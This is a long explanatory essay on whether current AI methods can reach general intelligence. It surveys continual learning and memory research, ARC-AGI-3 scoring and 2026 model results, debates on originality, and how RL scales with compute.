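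Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the main replies in a February 2026 interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He described pretraining and RL as between evolution and a human lifetime of learning. He said they are slow but give the model more knowledge of samurai, baseball and electronics than he has, and that this breadth may already be enough to make models better than people at everything. The model can pick up what is specific to a job through in-context learning, which he called a weaker and shorter-term version of learning at work. He thought training and in-context learning "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners.

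Amodei cited programming as evidence. Engineers can take six months to get to know a large body of code, while a model reads it into its context window. He added that users of Claude Code seldom complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code itself serves as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei replied that Patel had conceded the main point, that the context window is enough when the knowledge is written down.

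The disagreement is about how much of a job's knowledge exists as text or could be turned into text. Amodei thinks an AI video editor could collect this knowledge by looking through old interviews and past edits, reading what the audience writes online, and questioning the staff. The model would have to use a computer reliably, and he named the lack of this ability as one of the things holding up deployment. Patel reported that models were now about seven out of ten at picking clips, up from the five he had given them for such tasks eight months earlier. He still hired people to do it because the models did not improve as they worked with him.

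A context would have to be roughly 20 million tokens long to hold six months of full-time work, even if everything the worker learned came as text. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. The longest context windows at the start of 2026 held one or two million tokens. Amodei called closing this gap an engineering problem. Developers must train models on longer contexts and find enough memory on the chips to serve them. He suggested that models do badly on very long inputs partly because developers trained them on shorter ones.

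Besides having limited capacity, models fail to use information already inside their context window, according to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The model's processing does not carry this information forward well enough to affect what it writes next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed an extreme form of this in Pokémon. A longer window also preserves mistakes, as o3's play showed.

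Giving an agent better notes takes less hardware than updating its weights. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave an agent with frozen weights an external memory of verdicts on how its tasks had turned out, and of later corrections. With this memory, Mistral Large succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as it did with a fixed database to search. The memory also helped Claude Sonnet 5 solve 22 of 84 tasks (26%) that it had previously failed. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from feedback without any change to its weights, though someone or something had to tell it how each task had gone.

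Agents can write down methods as well as facts. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent that repeatedly meets the same kinds of bug revises a written skill for each kind and looks it up later. To keep the benefit, the agent has to decide which tasks each skill applies to, since good advice for one can be bad advice for another. Written skills suit programming well and would suit Patel's saxophone pupil badly, with an editor's sense of what makes a good clip probably somewhere in between.

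Another reply is that developers can retrain the model often. Kokotajlo, commenting on Patel's June essay, described how a company could add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. He expected a clumsy version first and a more elegant one later. At the time, he gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, mainly because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

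Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same discussion that RL could work much like human learning, since a worker mostly notices that something went well or badly and adjusts. Models are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each example, but he saw both as differences of degree that were already shrinking. He thought that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that nobody had yet made it into an easy product. He also thought that most useful tasks had other bottlenecks at the time. For example, models failed to match programmers who were given three hours, which is too short for learning on the job to explain much of the gap.

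Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for specialised language models, announced a product in January that works roughly along these lines. It would turn customers' records of use into training data. If a support worker edits a model's suggested reply, the edit becomes an example of what people prefer, and if a customer reopens a ticket, that counts as a failure. The system tests each update before release. The announcement gives no results, and the company says customers can adjust how "continuous" the training is. Google's customers can also tune its Gemini models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the main ones unchanged. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so every customer could have one. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are useful for small changes but can't turn the book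 into a motorcycle manual.

None of these replies involves a new paradigm of any size, except possibly daily retraining, which would amount to a new, never-ending training stage. If they are enough, the second premise of the argument from Pokémon is false for memory. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks they are enough and expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

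Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was also working on continual learning, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. He guessed, at about even odds, that an AI editor would be as good as a human editor with six months' experience in one to three years, and he was at least 95% confident that this would happen within ten. In another interview that month, he said he doubted that continual learning was needed. He suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe, because a model whose weights never change is easier to keep aligned with its developers' intentions. His company sells models with frozen weights, which gives him a reason to think well of them. But he also has access to unpublished research, and customers can check his claim that the coding agents do well without learning on the job.

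### Updating weights during use

Researchers use the term "continual learning" to mean different things. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines it for LLM agents as using experience and feedback to update the model's weights, the lasting state of its harness, or both. By that definition, an agent that keeps good notes is already a continual learner. Patel means something closer to how employees learn, so a company could announce that it had achieved continual learning without meeting his test.

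The most direct way to change the weights during use is test-time training. The model treats its input as a small training set and learns from it before replying. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) explains the idea with a toy network that sees only one token at a time and has no other memory:

1. The network reads a token, xₜ₋₁, and predicts the next.
2. The true next token, xₜ, is already in the text, so the software can compute the error, ℓₜ(W) = CE(f(xₜ₋₁; W), xₜ). Here f is the network, W its weights, and CE (cross-entropy) a measure that is large when the network gave the true token a low probability.
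3. The software adjusts the weights a little to reduce that error: Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁). The gradient ∇ℓₜ shows in which direction the error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the adjustment.
4. After repeating this for every token in the text, the network continues the text with its final weights.

Suppose the text mentions Mt. Moon several times. The toy network can't look back at those mentions, but each one raised the probability it gives to "Moon" after "Mt.", so it has a kind of memory. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but it happens later.

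But a model can learn to predict a text without learning to do a job better. If Claude had trained on its own notes while it wrongly believed it was past Mt. Moon, that belief would have gone into its weights, where it would have been harder to find and correct than a line in a file. The equations also start from a fixed set of initial weights, W₀. If the software resets the weights to W₀ for each new text, as it can, the model remembers more within a long session but carries none of that learning into the next.

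Google's Titans design, first published in December 2024, keeps the main model frozen and adds a small network that serves as long-term memory. The small network updates its weights whenever events differ from what it predicted. This takes much less computation than a huge context window. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, spreads the learning over the whole model. Some layers change quickly in response to new information, while others change slowly to preserve old knowledge. The idea comes from the brain, where waves of different frequencies coordinate groups of neurons.

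A model built this way, called HOPE, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. It had between 760 million and 1.3 billion weights, while outside estimates put Gemini 3 Pro at about a trillion, so nobody knew whether the advantage would hold at roughly a thousand times the size. The tests showed that HOPE retained information better, but not that it could pick up a new skill in a real setting, which is what Patel wants. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the idea was not new and probably just made the model forget a little less. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author, how far his results went towards continual learning, he said they might be enough but that he doubted it.

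In 2025, a group at MIT tried a different approach, called self-adapting language models. The model reads a passage and writes its own study material, such as a list of things that follow from the passage. Software then fine-tunes the model on this material and tests whether it can answer questions about the passage without seeing it. RL rewards the model for writing material that leads to good answers. The model answered 47% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when it trained on the passage alone. But as it learned one passage after another, it gradually did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

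Test-time training and Titans are moderate changes, since each keeps an LLM and adds a way of learning that LLMs now lack. Nested Learning is also moderate, though it alters more of the design. Self-adapting models are closer to a new training stage because they use the standard network and the standard kinds of training, arranged in a new loop. None of the four would replace LLMs in the way Sutton has in mind. This matters for timelines because developers have quickly added new training stages and made moderate changes before.

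### Forgetting, and deciding what to learn

The MIT model's decline is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which learning one thing badly damages what a network already knew. Researchers described it in small networks in 1989. A network spreads its knowledge over weights that many facts share, so adjusting them for a new task can harm its performance on an old one. The human brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly and fairly separately in the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly. Some of the evidence that Transformer's article cites suggests that larger LLMs might forget more than small ones.

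Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that trains an agent's weights while the agent is in use. An agent at work can't go back and retry a situation, so the system saves its experiences and trains on them repeatedly in the background. On one adversarial task, updating the weights caused less forgetting than in-context learning did, and the agent carried over more of what it had learned to later situations. One would expect the opposite if changing the weights were the main cause of forgetting. But a result on a single task is little evidence of whether a model could go on learning for months.

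*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, reports that RL causes less forgetting than training on data from elsewhere. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so its behaviour changes less. This supports the view that existing methods will go a long way, because companies already train their models heavily by RL. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning in context with learning in the weights and suggests combining them. It found that RL on tasks with checkable answers can improve how an agent uses retained experience. That may be part of the reason Opus 4.5 used its notes so much better than earlier models, though Anthropic has not said so.

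Liu sees forgetting as only half of the difficulty. To learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from whatever happens to it, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add new knowledge without overwriting the old. In all current designs, people prepare the data. Letting a model learn from users without that preparation would be risky, because hostile users could teach it to be racist, and the developer's safety tests would have been run on an earlier version of the model. A company might therefore keep the weights frozen even after it found a way to update them.

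Some systems built for narrow purposes do learn after delivery. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (June 2026) reported that MVTec, which makes image-recognition software for factories, had added a continual learning feature so that its models could adapt when production changes. A factory camera has a fixed job, and somebody can say whether a part is faulty, so it avoids most of the difficulties Liu describes.

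Amodei said in February 2026 that agents built on general models ran on a fixed set of weights and did not learn continuously. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. But in July, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that researchers were still pursuing different mechanisms, with some updating the context, some the weights and some a separate memory. They had no shared way to tell which worked best, so the paper proposes testing all the mechanisms on the same sequence of tasks.

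## Performance on unfamiliar problems

Claude Fable 5 got about three times as far in Pokémon FireRed as in a fan-made game for which it had no guide to recall. A sceptic could generalise that developers can raise a model's performance on almost any task by giving it enough practice on similar material, so a good performance may show only what they trained the model to do. On this view, tests of general intelligence have to use problems that are new to the system.

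### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, an AI researcher and co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, gave this objection its best-known form in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He distinguishes skill at a task from how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A program that has played millions of games of Go may beat every human player, but that does not show how quickly it would learn a different game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its latest test, defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

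Chollet and his colleagues argue in the paper that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if the underlying model knows enough about it and something can check the answers exactly. Companies have to pay for both, so automation spreads to the fields they invest in. They claim that human reasoning, by contrast, does not depend on knowledge of the field. That is too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know, but most people can pick up a simple new game in minutes.

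The paper gives no date for AGI. In spring 2026 it described machines that could adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" as "still well outside our reach".

Chollet wanted a new test because of a problem with his earlier ones, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle in those tests gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The official test puzzles are private, so a model can't have memorised them. But the foundation believes that recent models have been trained on so many similar puzzles that they hardly need to adapt. As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which wrote while solving a puzzle that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. The tests use this colour code, but the prompt had not mentioned it. The model must have seen ARC material in training, though this remark can't show how much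 of its score came from that training.

### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or what counts as winning. The player has to find this out by experimenting, and then plan how to win.

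Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic idea, while later ones combine everything the player has learned. The game waits for the player to move, so quick reactions don't help. The designers assumed only knowledge that nearly everybody has, such as that objects persist and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested the levels with software that played at random, and aimed to reject any level it would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

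The public can see 25 of the games. The foundation keeps the other 110 hidden and uses 55 of them to test commercial models. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones.

To check that people could solve the games, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play them. They got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The 486 players made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and an attempt usually lasted a few minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before.

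The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person would solve them all. The choice of games also favours people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report from the foundation, describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score on such a test shows a gap between AI and people, but not what share of human work it affects.

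### How the score penalises wasted actions

Persistence got Claude Opus 4.5 through much of Pokémon Red, but it earns little in ARC-AGI-3. The score for a level depends on how many actions the player used compared with a human baseline, which is the median count among the testers who finished that level. If h is the human count and a the AI's count, an AI that needs more actions than the baseline scores

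S = (h/a)²

In the paper's example, a person finishes a level in 10 actions and the AI finishes it in 100. The AI's score is the square of 10/100, or 1%. Without the squaring, it would be 10%. An AI that uses fewer actions than the person can earn a small bonus, and an unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the human count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its score for the whole game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625)/15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. An AI can therefore have a very low score and still understand part of a game. To save money, the foundation also stops an AI that reaches five times the human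 count on a level, so it would have cut off the 100-action attempt in its own example.

People also score below 100% on this scale. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records of play that the average human tester scored 48%. Many testers left levels unfinished, and about half of those who finished a level needed more actions than the median. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a post on the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto claims that humans reliably score above 90%. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate, and Alberto may be confusing the score with the claim that every game is solvable.

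### Results from March to October 2026

All the models in this table played the hidden games in the foundation's standard harness, which gives them no tools and no advice.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, best at the March release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable models | about 20% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% |

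The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from a rescoring in April. The baseline was originally the second-best of ten testers, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. Against that baseline, Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.37%. The rescoring makes little difference to the trend, which is a more than hundredfold rise in the best score in about six months.

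Language models were at first worse at these games than much simpler programs. The winning entry in a preview competition in summer 2025 scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that had learned by RL which actions were likely to change the image on the screen, and it searched largely at random for a winning sequence. Its score is not strictly comparable with the low scores of March 2026, which were on different games. But games of this kind were evidently not beyond existing techniques.

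GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the hidden games in another harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in this harness the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

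Thinking does not count as an action, so this measure does not account for how much computing the model needed. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted. The measure also does not account for what a player learned before the test.

Newer work has not changed these results. In October, *VISTA* (2026) tested a harness for visual reasoning with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used the public games, which the foundation does not accept as a measure of progress towards AGI. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), also from October, recorded people thinking aloud as they learned the games, so that researchers can compare human reasoning with the models'.

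### What the harness keeps

Astra's two scores differ by 37 percentage points because the harnesses let the model remember different things. In the standard harness, the model writes a reply before each action. The harness keeps that reply but discards the longer private reasoning behind it. When the conversation gets too long, the harness also deletes the oldest messages. The model therefore has to write down anything it will need later, much as Claude did in Pokémon.

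The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own products. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, summarises the older part instead of deleting it. It adds no information about the games.

OpenAI had pressed for this change in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the model worked out each game afresh at every action because it could not see its earlier plans. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score came from the harder, hidden games.

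Chollet accepted OpenAI's main point. He objects to harnesses that are made for the test or contain knowledge of its format, but he considers general settings fair if every customer can use them. The foundation now reports both kinds of score. Comparing scores from different harnesses is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

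Astra's results at other settings also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With private reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with private reasoning off but only 17.5% with a low amount of it. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

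The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. It also works unchanged on other tasks, unlike the harnesses that included advice about Pokémon. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The foundation adds that a future AGI should succeed even with the standard harness, and Astra has not fully shown that it can.

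### Whether the games were still unfamiliar

The practice objection also applies to ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and has not explained the model's jump in score. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the company may have trained the model on similar puzzles, though nothing shows that it used the actual games. The same doubt applies to Astra, since it came out even later.

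Guanghan Ning, who runs a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found some support for this suspicion. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Fable 5 and another model, Kimi K3. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

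Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that the unusual puzzle might be a single setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Both findings are consistent with Opus 5 having improved at new puzzles in general, and more so at the kind its developers cared about.

Practice on the 25 public games alone would probably not have been enough to do well on the hidden set. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another game. To help much on the hidden set, practice would have to cover a wide range of invented games, and a model that learned from them all would arguably have learned something general about exploring.

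The foundation calls Astra's result a "step-function change" but says it isn't proof of AGI, because the games are small, with fixed rules and a definite goal, while real problems are often open-ended. The designers also gave every game a solution, so a player can assume that one exists before finding it.

### Other games

*DiG-bench* (2026) tests models on text games whose rules the player has to discover. In a side experiment, it also rewrote the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text. People needed fewer steps than models in the original games, but not in the text versions. Part of the models' weakness in ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have been in spatial reasoning, as it was in Pokémon. The evidence is limited because the experiment covered only five games and some puzzles could not be translated exactly.

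Models have also faced new problems in commercial games, though under looser conditions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Slay the Spire, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. The model used the computer through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Epoch AI streamed the run. The cards and enemies change each time, so no walkthrough can give the right moves, and a player who dies has to start again. But fans have written a lot of strategic advice about the game.

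A better example is Slay the Spire 2, which came out after Sol's training cut-off. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed Sol, running in Codex, winning one of the game's randomised daily challenges. But the sequel shares many ideas with the original, and this was a single win. Sol also solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around.

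OpenAI listed these successes to argue that the ARC-AGI-3 harness had understated its model's ability, so it had a reason to choose the best ones. It did not report how many attempts each took. The successes show that Sol could play some unfamiliar games well with ordinary tools, but not how often it would fail.

### Whether tests can show originality

A deeper version of the objection is that no test of this kind measures what matters. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with fellow AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that general intelligence depends on the ability to originate ideas. He thinks a child mostly forms the concept of a chair independently and later learns the word for it, while an LLM takes the concept from text that people wrote. He counts reinventing an old idea without help as originating it.

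Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to take longer because he thinks a mind with this ability probably needs several algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. Evolution found them by testing whole organisms over whole lifetimes, whereas AI developers mostly get feedback on short tasks. He also thinks the ideas are missing from the training data, because people publish their conclusions and leave out nearly all the false starts and half-formed thoughts that led to them. He argues that when LLMs did impressive things, people should have concluded partly that those things require less general intelligence than everybody had assumed.

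He distrusts benchmarks for a related reason. Their tasks have to be short, have clear answers and resemble one another, which makes them easy to train for and a poor guide to how a mind would handle a long, unclear problem. He declined to rely on a test similar to ARC-AGI when Demski asked whether one could capture his view. Astra's score therefore doesn't contradict anything he predicted, but if no test result can count against a view, it is hard to tell whether the view is right.

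Benson-Tilsen did offer some predictions. Over the next few years, he thought, LLMs would probably not do the following:

- invent, on their own, many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as those people invent
- do insightful science on their own
- match the LLMs of 2025 with 300 times less training data.

Demski replied that creativity comes in degrees and that LLMs already have a little. He cited a study in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function during training, and could sometimes write out the function's code afterwards. He expected this ability to grow with larger models and better training. Benson-Tilsen answered that the model had only connected a new name to something it already understood.

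On data, Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a person encounters. Some of these models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Benson-Tilsen replied that this is far below current models. Demski found it impressive for such small budgets and said he would once have predicted it was impossible.

He also warned that people tend to redefine creativity as whatever AI can't do yet. That complaint is fair about the debate in general, but less fair about Benson-Tilsen, who listed things that could happen.

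Demski's most important reply was that AI may not need much originality to speed up AI research. He thinks the field has far more ideas than it has had time to try. If models could do thirty years of students' programming in a few weeks, people could test those ideas and combine the good ones. Benson-Tilsen doubted that this would more than double the speed of the research that matters, because the missing ideas take a long struggle to find, which more spare time does not shorten.

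Demski and Benson-Tilsen did not persuade each other, though Demski lowered his probability of self-improving superintelligence by about 2030 from 50% to 30%. Benson-Tilsen put the probability at around 1% or less.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a related criticism in November 2025 when he said that models generalise far worse than people. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this claim, and Astra learned its hidden games in fewer actions than people did. But Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read, so it may still generalise worse from a given amount of experience. Benson-Tilsen's prediction about training data tests that more directly.

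### What AI results in mathematics answer

In the 2025 debate, Demski said that when he asked LLMs to prove a new theorem, they usually produced a plausible argument that assumed what it was supposed to prove. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades. The conjecture is that in any network where no single link is the only connection between two parts, one can choose loops that together use every link exactly twice.

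If the proof is right, the model cannot have copied it, because nobody had written one. That is strong evidence against the view that LLMs only retrieve what they were trained on, or that they fail as soon as a problem differs from textbook problems.

It does not settle whether LLMs can originate ideas in Benson-Tilsen's sense. People had posed the conjecture and defined its terms, and a model might prove it by combining known techniques in a way nobody had tried. Demski calls everything such combinations can reach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, and expects it to include a great deal. A proof may also contain a new concept, but the best evidence that the concept is good would be mathematicians using it in other work, which takes time.

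Mathematics also meets both conditions that Chollet and his colleagues set for automation. Models train on an enormous amount of it, and software can check a fully formal proof exactly. Success there is weaker evidence about fields such as history or management, where nobody can check answers that way. AI research falls in between, because an experiment can show whether a new training method works, but a large one may take months and cost millions of dollars.

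## What more compute and reinforcement learning can supply

Anyone who denies the second premise of the argument from Pokémon has to explain how AI systems will gain the abilities they lack. They usually answer that pretraining and RL, which developers already have, will be enough given more computing power and a wider range of practice tasks.

### What each kind of training adds

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a text and the software corrects it straight away. A post by Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site gives the example of "The sky is". If an untrained model gives "blue" a probability of 0.001%, the software strengthens the connections that favoured "blue". The model gets trillions of these corrections, on nearly every subject people have written about. Understanding a subject helps the model predict text about it, so the model acquires knowledge and some ability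 to reason.

But published text seldom shows how its author noticed a mistake and recovered from it. RL can fill this gap because the model learns from its own attempts. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, described the procedure for a mathematics problem in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*:

1. The model makes a hundred or so separate attempts at the problem.
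2. Software compares each final answer with the correct one.
3. The software makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely.

A common version of RL compares each attempt's score with the average score for attempts at the same problem. If 3 attempts out of 100 succeed and a success is worth 1 point, the average is 0.03. Each success then counts as +0.97 and each failure as −0.03, so training pushes the model hard towards the three attempts that worked. If all 100 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

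RL can greatly improve a model at tasks where it already sometimes succeeds. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, RL and other training after pretraining produced eighteen months of OpenAI's progress, including the step from chatbots to reasoning models. The claim comes from outside analysts, though, not from OpenAI.

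### Practice on long tasks

RL could plausibly teach executive function too. If a model plays a long game many times and can keep notes, it will tend to get further in the attempts where it records useful facts, checks them and abandons failing plans. RL makes everything the model did in those attempts more likely, including the note-taking, so nobody has to specify what a good note looks like. One commenter on *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* expected companies to give models a permanent memory and long tasks, and use RL to teach them how to use the memory.

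Another commenter thought Pokémon would be excellent practice because Claude was bad at it without being hopeless. Someone objected that a model trained on Pokémon would learn only to play Pokémon, and that programming would teach more because each task needs a different solution. The commenter replied that the training would use Pokémon-like games in general. A program could generate an unlimited number of them, each with a large world, a series of obstacles, objects to carry and a few possible actions at any point. Simple language models could play the other characters. The games would not have to be fun or look good.

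In such a game, a player who dies or gets stuck can go back and try again. The commenter argued that this would reward a model for learning by trial and error, remembering what happened long ago, and making a new plan when the old one fails, all abilities Claude lacked. But the commenter admitted that earlier attempts to train AI on unlimited generated games "haven't worked that well".

Karpathy's history of the field suggests one reason earlier attempts failed. At OpenAI he worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with no knowledge of language or the world, so it pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward. Developers now train such agents on top of a language model, which has already learned what a button is for. A language model would have the same advantage in generated games.

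Karpathy still thinks the years the field spent on RL in games were a misstep. He wanted an agent that could do work like an accountant's, and did not see how games would lead to one. Games from a single generator might also share patterns that the model could learn instead of learning to plan. For example, if every locked door had its key in the next room, the model would do well by always looking there.

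### Enough for office work, or enough for AGI

Some claims that current methods suffice are about automating white-collar work rather than reaching AGI. In a May 2025 interview with Patel, Sholto Douglas and his Anthropic colleague Trenton Bricken argued that even if algorithms stopped improving, companies could collect data on one white-collar task after another and train models on them, because the work is valuable enough to justify the cost. They expected this to automate white-collar work within about five years. Their argument allows for models that remain very uneven in ability and never become generally intelligent.

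Amodei made a broader claim in the February 2026 interview in which he said that training and in-context learning might be enough for a "country of geniuses". He said RL was scaling much as pretraining had, with each tenfold increase in RL training adding about the same amount to a model's score on many kinds of task. Early language models generalised poorly because they learned from narrow collections of text, and models began to generalise with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the internet. He thought RL was going through the same change as developers moved from mathematics competitions to many other tasks.

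Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that progress was coming from larger base models, RL for reasoning, more thinking time and better harnesses for agents. Extrapolating from these, he thought that by 2028 models might reason better than people and complete projects lasting several weeks. But he thought companies could not keep increasing their spending and research staff at the same rate much beyond 2030. Unless AI was good enough by about then to speed up its own development, he expected progress to slow. He therefore considered AGI by 2030 a serious possibility but not certain.

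Patel disputed Douglas and Bricken's claim in his June 2025 essay but has since accepted much of the case about office work. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he agrees that companies can train models in advance for the common tasks of an analyst or an accountant. It would not be worth training a person who had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, but it can be worth training a model that way because the company trains it once and spreads the cost over billions of uses.

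He still thinks some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. So he thinks the value of preparing a model in advance depends more on the nature of each job than on AI research.

For AGI, the inefficiency of training matters more. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models learn more from each token, but that can't close the gap if the standard formula for pretraining holds. The formula comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022:

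L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the model's prediction error, N its number of weights and D the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants. An infinitely large model would have no error from the term A/N^α, so it could reach the same L with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data than a model that balances size and data optimally. With the paper's exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is a factor of about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. On his figures, people need at least tens of thousands of times less data.

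This is a strong argument against relying on size alone to match human learning. It has little bearing on better algorithms or better data, since either could change the constants. Inefficient learning prevents AGI only if much of cognitive work involves things nobody can collect data on beforehand.

### How returns have scaled

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, and was still rising by about 14 points a year in the summer of 2026. The faster growth began at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and had continued for two years, which is good evidence that the overall approach had not stalled. But the index measures the result of everything companies do, including larger pretraining runs and better data, so it doesn't separate out the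 contribution of RL. Companies also increased their spending enormously to keep up this rate.

The philosopher Toby Ord tried to isolate the effect of RL in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* and concluded that a developer typically needs 10,000 times more RL compute to match the gain from letting a model think 100 times longer. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), his main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. With 100 times more thinking, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more RL, it rose from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain.

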